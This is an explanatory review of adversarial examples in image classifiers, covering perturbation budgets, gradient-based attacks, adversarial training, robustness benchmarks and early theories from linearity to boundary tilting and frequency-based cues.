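# What adversarial examples reveal about how image classifiers work, and what remains unexplained

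## What an adversarial example is and what it tests

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list. The best classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs rather than from rules written by a programmer. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, while a person still recognises what it shows. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after more than a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

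Most of the literature treats adversarial examples as a security problem, but they are also useful as scientific instruments. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares them to the visual illusions psychologists use to study human sight. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. One explanation is that living among rectangular buildings gives people expectations that affect how they see the line. The illusion is useful to psychologists because it reveals an assumption that goes unnoticed in ordinary viewing. An adversarial example may do the same for a network, though saying exactly what it reveals takes some care.

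### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Each value runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide the values by 255 to rescale them to between 0 and 1. The classifier uses these values to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and picks the class with the highest logit.

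The simplest classifier computes a single weighted sum of the pixel values for each class. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, works through a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The class "dog" has the weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and an offset of 3.2, so its logit is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. With their own weights and offsets, "cat" gets −96.8 and "ship" gets 60.75, so the classifier picks "dog", the class with the highest logit. (The slide prints 61.95 for "ship" because it leaves out the offset.)

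A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear function between layers, so that each layer works on the results of the one before. A feature is any function of the image that the network computes and can use as evidence for a class. Some features match things people can name, such as an edge or a patch of fur, but the definition doesn't require this.

Two network designs recur in this literature. A convolutional network passes small grids of weights over the whole image, so a local pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and each layer mixes information between all of them in proportions that depend on their contents.

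A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* divides training into two parts: defining a loss, a number that measures how bad the scores are on the training images, and searching for weights that make it small. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p for the correct class, which is 0.41 when that class has 67% and 2.41 when it has 9%. The search uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of images and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

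Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on labelled images not used in training. Three data sets supply most of the evidence. MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky made with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and most networks receive each one as 150,528 values. Accuracy on all three is now high. The highest ordinary accuracies in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) are 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

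### How small is small

Write x for an image, y for its correct class, f(x) for the logits and δ for the change, or perturbation, that someone adds. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, count δ as successful when two conditions hold:

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ lies in an allowed set.

The allowed set should contain only changes that leave the true class the same. There is no formula for whether a person still sees a dog, so researchers limit the size of the change instead. They require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is a norm (a measure of length) of the change δ, and ε is the perturbation budget. The two most common norms are the ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), which is the ordinary length of the whole change.

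The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of its range. The longest permitted change moves every value by the full 8 steps and has an ℓ2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or 1.74. By comparison, two images of pure random noise are about 22.6 apart, the square root of the expected squared distance of 512 that Salvatore and colleagues calculate. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of a little over 2 steps per value if spread evenly, or half the range if applied to a single value. ImageNet studies commonly use 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

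Norms only crudely approximate how people see differences between images. Maji (2026) shows students three images at exactly the same ℓ2 distance from one original to illustrate that distances between whole images can be very unintuitive. Researchers still use norms because the budgets are so small that hardly any change within them could alter what a person sees. However, a change outside the budget may still be invisible, and two changes of equal size may not be equally visible.

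The toy classifier illustrates the definition. Suppose the budget allows each of the image's four pixels to change by up to 8. The dog logit is 377 higher than the ship logit, and the two sets of weights differ by 1.5, 1.05, 1.9 and 0.3, so the lead can shrink by at most 8 × 4.75 = 38. The lead over "cat" is even larger and can shrink by at most 57, so no adversarial example exists for this image within the budget. This is harder to prove for a deep network.

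### Searching for the worst change

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the same gradients as training, with the roles reversed: the weights stay fixed and the pixels move, in the direction that raises the loss. In the ℓ∞ case one step is

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ, y) ),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels, and η the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each value should go up or down. P is the projection: it returns any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and keeps every value within the legal range of pixels. The search starts at the original image or at a random point near it and repeats the step, recomputing the gradient each time.

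Searches of this kind need the network's weights, which makes them "white-box" attacks. A "black-box" attack uses only the network's outputs. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need the target network's outputs either, because a perturbation made for one network often causes another to misclassify the image too, which researchers call transfer.

PGD also provides the usual way of making networks less vulnerable. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, replaces the ordinary aim of training with

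min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the weights. The inner maximum is the worst perturbation for each training image, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is training as before, on the perturbed images with their original labels. Since every change to the weights changes which perturbations are worst, the search has to run anew at each step, and training costs several times as much. A network with this training is a robust network, and one with ordinary training a standard network. The word "robust" promises only relative resistance.

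### Why a measured score is a ceiling

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest available attack within the budget. Ideally, we would know the share for which no successful perturbation within the budget exists. But if the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image all lie well inside the permitted range, each can take 17 settings within the 8/255 budget. The image then has 17 to the power 3,072 neighbours, a number with 3,780 digits, which is too many to check. There is no general shortcut, because the exact calculation is NP-hard (in practice, intractable as size grows) even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note.

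A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that image. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Methods that prove a network's answer stays the same for every perturbation within the budget give a lower bound, usually a loose one. Occasionally the two bounds nearly meet. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports an MNIST network with 93.96% accuracy under attack and a proven minimum of 93.32%.

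More often the bound was loose, for mundane reasons. One comes from the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this state without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy was 81.30% on ordinary images and 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack. A wider set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

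That wider set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without any tuning by hand. It has four parts. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a ratio of differences between logits,

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

which stays the same however one scales the logits. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the set to 49 published networks whose answers involve no randomness and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues held up comparatively well, going from 47.04% to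 44.04%.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. It fixes the budgets and excludes designs that tend to defeat attacks without making the answers more stable, such as networks with random components. Its scores can still be too high. The original claim for one network was 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and running Square Attack with thirty restarts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.40%. Claims about what robust networks have learned are therefore uncertain too, and those from before 2020 deserve some suspicion where they rest on a single weak attack.

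Robust accuracy has improved since then but remains well below accuracy on ordinary images. The best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 reached 66.56% in 2021. In Bunzel's survey of July 2026, the best network reached 75.28%, while its accuracy on ordinary images was 93.6%. The average robust accuracy across 98 such networks was 53.44%.

### What a perturbation is evidence of

Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Its accuracy differs from that of the best robust network by 1.2 percentage points on ordinary test images, or 118 images out of 10,000, and by 75 points under attack with the same budget. The two networks therefore apply different rules, even though their test accuracies are nearly the same.

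A classifier gives an answer for every possible array of pixel values, but a test set checks only a few thousand of them, all from the same source as the training images. Many different rules can give the same answers on those images. In ordinary photographs, a dog's outline appears together with its fur and with faint regularities left by cameras and image compression, so a rule that uses any one of these may score well. High test accuracy shows that the network has found some rule that works on such photographs, but not which rule it found.

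Telling the rules apart requires images in which the cues vary separately. A perturbation produces such an image by changing something else while leaving the outline and the fur looking the same to a person. If the network's answer changes too, its rule responds to that something else, at least near this image. But all 3,072 values may have changed together, so the result doesn't show which aspect of the change mattered or whether it plays any part when the network classifies an untouched photograph.

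Perturbations made to fool one network often fool others too, an effect called transfer. Croce and colleagues found strong transfer from standard networks to both standard and robust ones, and between robust networks, but poor transfer from robust networks to standard ones. Separately trained networks therefore share some sensitivities, which need to be explained by the data, the training or the design rather than by accidents of one network's weights.

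Writers on the subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a network makes mistakes, that it uses cues people do not use, and that it lacks the concept.

That the network errs is what a successful attack establishes, given that a person still sees the original class. One image is enough.

The claim that a network uses cues people do not use applies to ordinary photographs as well as perturbed ones. To support it, an experimenter has to show that the pattern in the perturbation also carries information about the class in ordinary images, and that the network relies on it there. Alternatively, the perturbation may push the image into a region where training left the network's answers more or less arbitrary, in which case the error need not correspond to any useful cue. Researchers began testing this in 2019 with experiments on non-robust features, which are predictive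 patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

An error on an adversarial example is not enough to show that a network lacks the concept of a dog. A network might add up its evidence for "dog", with 3 points from the animal's shape and 5 from a faint pattern in the pixels. A perturbation that reverses the pattern changes the total from 8 to −2, and the answer becomes "cat". The network still registers the shape correctly, but the pattern now outweighs it. Similarly, people who misjudge the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still have the concept of length. Perfect robust accuracy would not show that a network has the concept of a dog either, because it would guarantee stable answers only within a small distance of the test photographs. Croce and colleagues treat robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient even for robustness in general.

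## 2013 to 2016: The discovery and the first explanations

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network able to classify new photographs can still give nearly identical photographs different answers. Researchers had generally assumed that it would give them the same answer. The paper stated this assumption precisely, as the expectation that every image within a small enough radius of a training image should get a high probability of the correct class. Generalising between very different images had seemed harder, yet a deep network can correctly label two pictures of a car taken from different angles, even though they differ at almost every pixel.

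### The search and what it found

Given an image x and a wrong class l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the network answer l while every pixel stays in its legal range. This is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l)

instead, where L is the loss and the constant c sets how heavily the length of the change counts. They then searched over values of c.

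Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, including AlexNet, a convolutional network that Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained on ImageNet in 2012. The search altered a series of photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly so that the network labeled them all "ostrich". Over 64 images, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 steps out of 255. Random noise reduced accuracy far less. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a pixel, left the digits barely legible, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes of about 0.06 in the directions the search found reduced accuracy to zero.

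Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the exact perturbation depends on chance details of one training run. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. The table gives each network's error rate on test digits with perturbations made for A.

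| Change to the test digits | Network A | Network B (other layer sizes, same images) | Network C (same layer sizes, other images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same directions, lengthened to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations that changed network A's classifications hardly transferred to network C, since changing C's classifications may take slightly larger ones. Enlarging them by about two thirds raised C's error rate to 43%, sixteen times the rate for noise of the same size. The two networks had no training images in common, so the sensitivity can't come only from quirks of the images used to train A.

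This first evidence of transfer in deep networks was limited to small, non-convolutional networks that classified digits. In a related experiment, transfer was also weaker in one direction. Perturbations made for a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units on 20.3% of digits, but perturbations made for the smaller network fooled the larger one on only 6.6%.

In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues examined whether individual units carry meaning. Researchers often interpret a unit, which is a single number in a layer, by collecting the images that activate it most. The paper compared such collections for single units with collections for random weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer, and the two kinds looked equally coherent. For example, one unit picked out digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and one random mixture picked out digits with a loop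 at the lower left. Results were similar for AlexNet on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in separate units. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they judged by eye a few top-ranked images for each unit or mixture. It does show that such collections establish little about what a unit responds to. The collections contain only natural images, and a unit that seems to respond to a diagonal stroke in those may respond to something else after small changes to the pixels.

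### The idea of rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely rare, so test sets almost never contain one, but are scattered so finely that one lies close to every image. They compared these inputs to the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the real numbers but can be found arbitrarily close to any of them.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the comparison concrete with a classifier that has to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. A number drawn at random from the real line is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. The example shows that high test accuracy is compatible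 with vulnerability at every input. But it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule, and Szegedy and colleagues had only suggested that the strong non-linearity of deep networks makes it possible.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" estimated how much a network could amplify a small change by calculating, for each of AlexNet's eight layers, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The factors range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the layers that only rescale activations. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples. But the product is only an upper limit, which real changes may never approach, so its large size doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist.

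### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. This was unexpected because most people at the time thought of deep networks as highly non-linear, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

Their argument starts with a single weighted sum. If w is the list of weights and δ the perturbation, then

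w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ.

If no input value may change by more than ε, the most damaging change moves each value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, this shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows in proportion to n, even when the limit on each pixel stays the same.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 inputs. With weights of size m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the small contributions cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.017. If a two-class model gives an image a score of 0.5, or a 62% probability of "dog", random signs leave the probability at about 62%, while the aligned perturbation lowers it to 39% and changes the answer. At ImageNet size, with 150,528 inputs and the same weights, the aligned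 shift is about 47 and the random one about 0.12.

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves much like one over short distances. The most popular units either pass a sum on unchanged or output zero, and designers chose them because near-linear behaviour makes training easier. If so, the gradient of the loss at an image should play the part of the weights, and one step should be enough:

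δ = ε · sign ∇L(x, y).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to one PGD step of size ε.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the single step gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, reached 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it for MNIST, arguing that each pixel there is essentially ink or no ink. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images. On ImageNet, an ε of only 0.007 made GoogLeNet, a larger convolutional network, mislabel a panda as a gibbon.

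For their most direct evidence against pockets, they took an image of a 4, moved it steadily along the gradient-sign direction, and plotted all ten logits. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and once the classification became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range. The errors therefore filled broad, connected regions, at least along that direction.

Broad regions also help explain transfer. A perturbation only needs to point in roughly the right direction, and networks trained on the same task may learn roughly the same weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving adversarial examples made for the maxout network to two simpler classifiers: a linear one and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points in the space of images. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both got an image wrong, they gave the same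 wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a large share of the transfer but not all of it.

They also tried several simpler remedies. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped. The average still misclassified 91.1% of images perturbed against all twelve and 87.9% of those perturbed against only one. Training on random noise left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel in the sum. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. This fits the theory, because the RBF network is the least linear of the models. However, when they tried to train deep networks with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist attack, accuracy was poor even on the training images.

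Goodfellow and colleagues went further and wrote that such classifiers do not learn the true concepts behind the labels, but errors on adversarial examples are not enough to establish this.

Later researchers disputed how linear networks are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test that divides the straight path from an image to its adversarial example into segments on which the network is exactly linear. The two ends lay in different linear regions, and the path crossed more regions than a path in a random direction did. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. It does refute the strict version, in which both images share one linear region. A looser version could survive, because the test counts the changes in slope along the path but doesn't measure their size, and a network whose slope changes many times by small amounts can still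 be nearly linear.

### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin objected to an earlier step in the argument. The shift w · δ grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score w · x, as long as the weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes. In the worked example, going from 3,072 to 150,528 inputs multiplies the shift by 49 and the gap between the classes by about 49, so their ratio, which is what matters, stays about the same.

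They checked this by training linear support vector machines, classifiers that place their boundary as far as they can from the nearest training images, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One was trained on the ordinary 28 by 28 images and another on versions enlarged to 200 by 200, with 51 times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the test digits, they needed a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier any easier to fool.

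Part of the linear argument still holds despite the objection. An aligned perturbation has √n times the effect of a random one, a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. High dimension therefore explains why networks that tolerate a lot of noise can fail under a small directed change, but not why that change can be so small compared with the distance between classes.

Tanay and Griffin showed that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They built two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh every pixel in the right half equally. Changing an image from the black class in the direction of these weights turns its right half grey and then white, which makes it a genuine member of the other class. The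 classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

Their own explanation attributes adversarial examples to the angle of the classifier's boundary. Natural images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of possible pixel arrays. To classify them correctly, the boundary must cross the sheet between the classes, but it also extends beyond the sheet, where no training image constrains it. If the boundary tilts toward the sheet, it can lie close to the images.

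A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose each image consists of two values, a and b. One class has a = 1, the other has a = −1, and b is always within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of a is always right, and fooling it takes a change of 1. A classifier that uses the sign of a + 10b is also always right, because 10b never exceeds 0.01. But lowering b by slightly more than 0.1 changes the second classifier's answer for the first class, so fooling it takes only about a tenth of the change.

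Tanay and Griffin measured the lean as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. In the example the angle is 84 degrees. They also calculated that a lean may have little effect on accuracy. If the data follow a normal distribution and their variance is a million times smaller along the leaning direction, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of images.

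On the 3s and 7s, the size of this lean depended on regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights. With a strong penalty, the angle was about 4 degrees, and the perturbations looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. With a weak penalty, it was about 83 degrees, the perturbations looked like random noise, and the error rate on test images had begun to rise. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting, which means learning accidental features of the training images at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

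One of their own results fits this explanation badly. When they rescaled each pixel to the same variance before training, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the classifier leaned further, at an angle of about 86 degrees. A classifier can therefore lean and still generalise well, so the word "overfitting" may mislead. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which is hard to explain by accidents of the training set, although the two halves do share the same low-variance directions. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later extended the idea, conjecturing that adversarial training works by removing the lean.

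### Confident answers far from any photograph

Tilting concerns images very close to natural ones. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already studied images much further from natural ones. They searched for any image that a network would classify with high probability, without starting from a photograph. These fooling images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they have no original class for a person to recognise.

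Their main method imitated evolution. A program altered images at random and kept, for each class, the image to which the classifier had given the highest probability so far. When the program altered pixels independently, the results looked like television static. Within 50 rounds, it had produced images of this kind that an MNIST classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence for every digit. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence over the thousand ImageNet classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes reached at least 99%. The program did much better when it evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs.

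Many of these patterns contained a recognisable fragment of the object named by the label. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" image had orange on blue. Removing some copies of a repeated fragment usually lowered the network's confidence a little, which suggests that the network was adding up local evidence and making little use of the overall arrangement. Networks with different architectures used some of the same evidence. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, compared with about 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand classes.

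Nguyen and colleagues attributed the high confidence to how classifiers divide up the space of possible images. A classifier has to assign every image to some class, so the region it labels "baseball" can be far larger than the part containing photographs of baseballs. Far from the boundaries of that region, confidence can be very high. Goodfellow and colleagues found much the same with random noise. Their maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of noise images, while an RBF network never did. A linear score keeps growing with distance from the training data, so one would expect high confidence on noise.

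Adding a class for fooling images gave mixed results. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of retraining did not help. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of formula into the new class. It had apparently learned what the generator's images look like, which is easier than learning what a photograph of a baseball must contain.

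### One perturbation for most images

If each image had its own independent pockets of error, a perturbation that fools a network on one photograph should rarely fool it on another. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes the network's answer on most natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of photographs one at a time. When the current v doesn't change the answer for a photograph, the algorithm finds the smallest addition to v that would, adds it, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit.

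"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" (2016) used 10,000 training images to compute a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding it to 50,000 other photographs changed the predicted label on 93.7% of them for the most vulnerable network and 77.8% for the least vulnerable. These are not quite error rates, because the figures include photographs the network had already mislabeled. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

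The same perturbations also transferred between networks. One made for VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, changed at least 53% of the predictions made by each of the other five networks. The lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39.2%. These results extended the evidence of transfer from small networks that classify digits to large networks trained on photographs.

To explain the effect, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the directions in which the boundary lies closest to different images. A two-class linear classifier has only one such direction, at right angles to its flat boundary, and it works for every image. If the orientation of a network's boundary near one image were completely unrelated to its orientation near others, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one that fools the network, which they estimated at roughly 20,000 in ℓ2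 length. Their universal perturbations had a length of only 2,000. They then collected the shortest perturbations for many images and found that a few directions accounted for much of the variation among them. A random vector of length 2,000 changed about 10% of the network's answers, while one drawn at random from the 100 most common directions changed nearly 38%, on images not used to find those directions.

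The networks' decision boundaries are thus between flat and irregular. There are many harmful directions, and five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet were almost at right angles to one another, but the same directions work on many images. Retraining a network on universal perturbations lowered the fooling rate of newly made ones from 93.7% to 76.2%, and further rounds brought no improvement, evidently because other shared directions remained.

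### What was settled by 2016

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner judged that nearly all the early intuitions about adversarial examples had been wrong. Transfer between networks ruled out the idea that each vulnerability is peculiar to one network. The straight-line plots and universal perturbations made isolated pockets very unlikely as the main cause. Simple linear classifiers are also vulnerable, so vulnerability does not require depth or strong non-linearity. The black and white half-images show that linearity and high dimension alone are not enough to cause it.

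None of this explained why separately trained networks become sensitive to changes in the same directions. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the networks learn similar weights, but this doesn't explain why training favours those weights. Some later researchers looked for the reason in predictive patterns common to the training data, and others looked in the geometry of the networks' internal features. In 2019, Wiyatno and colleagues still described the cause as an open question.

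The early theories also left open what role the harmful directions play in ordinary photographs. On Tanay and Griffin's account, a network can respond strongly to changes in a direction along which natural images barely vary, so that direction has almost no effect on how the network classifies unaltered images. None of these experiments tested whether the small variation in that direction instead helps to predict the class.

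## From 2017: Texture, fine detail and the cues classifiers use

From 2017, researchers tested which cues in ordinary photographs classifiers depend on. They removed or swapped cues such as fine detail, surface texture or outline, and measured how the classifiers' answers changed. Most of these changes to the images are plainly visible and far exceed any limit on perturbation size, so the resulting images are not adversarial examples.

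### Photographs without their fine detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how networks so sensitive to small perturbations could classify new photographs so well. They suspected that training and test photographs share superficial regularities, and that a network can score well by learning those. To test this, they filtered the images' spatial frequencies, which changed the regularities but kept the objects recognisable.

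Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths, directions and strengths, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each. Wide stripes (low frequencies) carry gradual changes in brightness, such as a dark animal against a pale sky, while narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry fine detail such as fur. Each colour channel of a 32 by 32 image has 1,024 such patterns. In natural photographs, a pattern's power is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its frequency, so people can still recognise the object after many of the high frequencies are removed.

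Jo and Bengio made two altered copies of CIFAR-10. The low-frequency copy kept only the components within a radius of 11 around the lowest frequency, about 37% of the total. The other copy lost about a tenth of its components, picked at random once and then the same for every image. A 200-layer network trained on each version had these error rates:

| Training images | Original test images | Low-frequency test images | Randomly filtered test images |
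|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

The network trained on low-frequency images misclassified only 6.35% of the original photographs, so the 37% of frequency components left in those images hold nearly all the information the task requires. The network trained on the originals had access to the same information but relied on fine detail, and its error rate more than quadrupled when that detail was removed. Depth made little difference, since a 92-layer network had almost the same largest gap of 28 percentage points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the gaps were no larger than 8 points.

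Jo and Bengio concluded that networks learn surface regularities rather than abstract concepts. Their results are better evidence that networks learn the regularities than that they fail to learn the concepts. Training on all three versions of the images shrank the gap in accuracy to under 2 points. They attributed this to the networks learning a superficial tolerance of these particular filters, but the networks may have learned a better rule, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. They also judged by eye, without testing people, that the filtered objects were still easy to recognise.

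In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues named this kind of behaviour shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on images from the same source as the training images but fails when conditions change, even though the task is the same. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. This differs from overfitting because the snow also predicts the class in new photographs from the same collection.

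### What fine detail reveals about the class

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. With only the lowest frequencies left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. With only high frequencies left, the images were nearly invisible until the researchers amplified their contrast, and accuracy reached 50%. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Fine detail that people hardly see therefore carries a lot of information about the class. However, these networks had trained only on filtered images, so the result does not show how much a network trained on ordinary images uses such detail.

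Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, came closer to answering that. They split CIFAR-10 test images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to people, and a high-frequency remainder, which is barely visible. They show eight images for which an ordinary network labelled the original and the remainder correctly but mislabelled the low-frequency part. These examples were selected, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

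Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of images, then tested them on whole photographs. Networks trained on low frequencies reached 75.16% accuracy, while those trained on high frequencies reached 9.97%, which is chance level for ten classes. Yin and colleagues found 50% accuracy on ImageNet after training on high frequencies, but their test images also contained only high frequencies. Whole photographs contain strong broad patterns that a network trained on fine detail has never encountered, so a rule learned from fine detail alone can work well on filtered images and fail on complete ones.

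### Are perturbations just high-frequency noise?

These findings suggest a simple explanation for adversarial examples, that perturbations alter fine detail that networks use and people ignore. This idea remains common, and Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, describe adversarial perturbations as typically composed of high-frequency signals.

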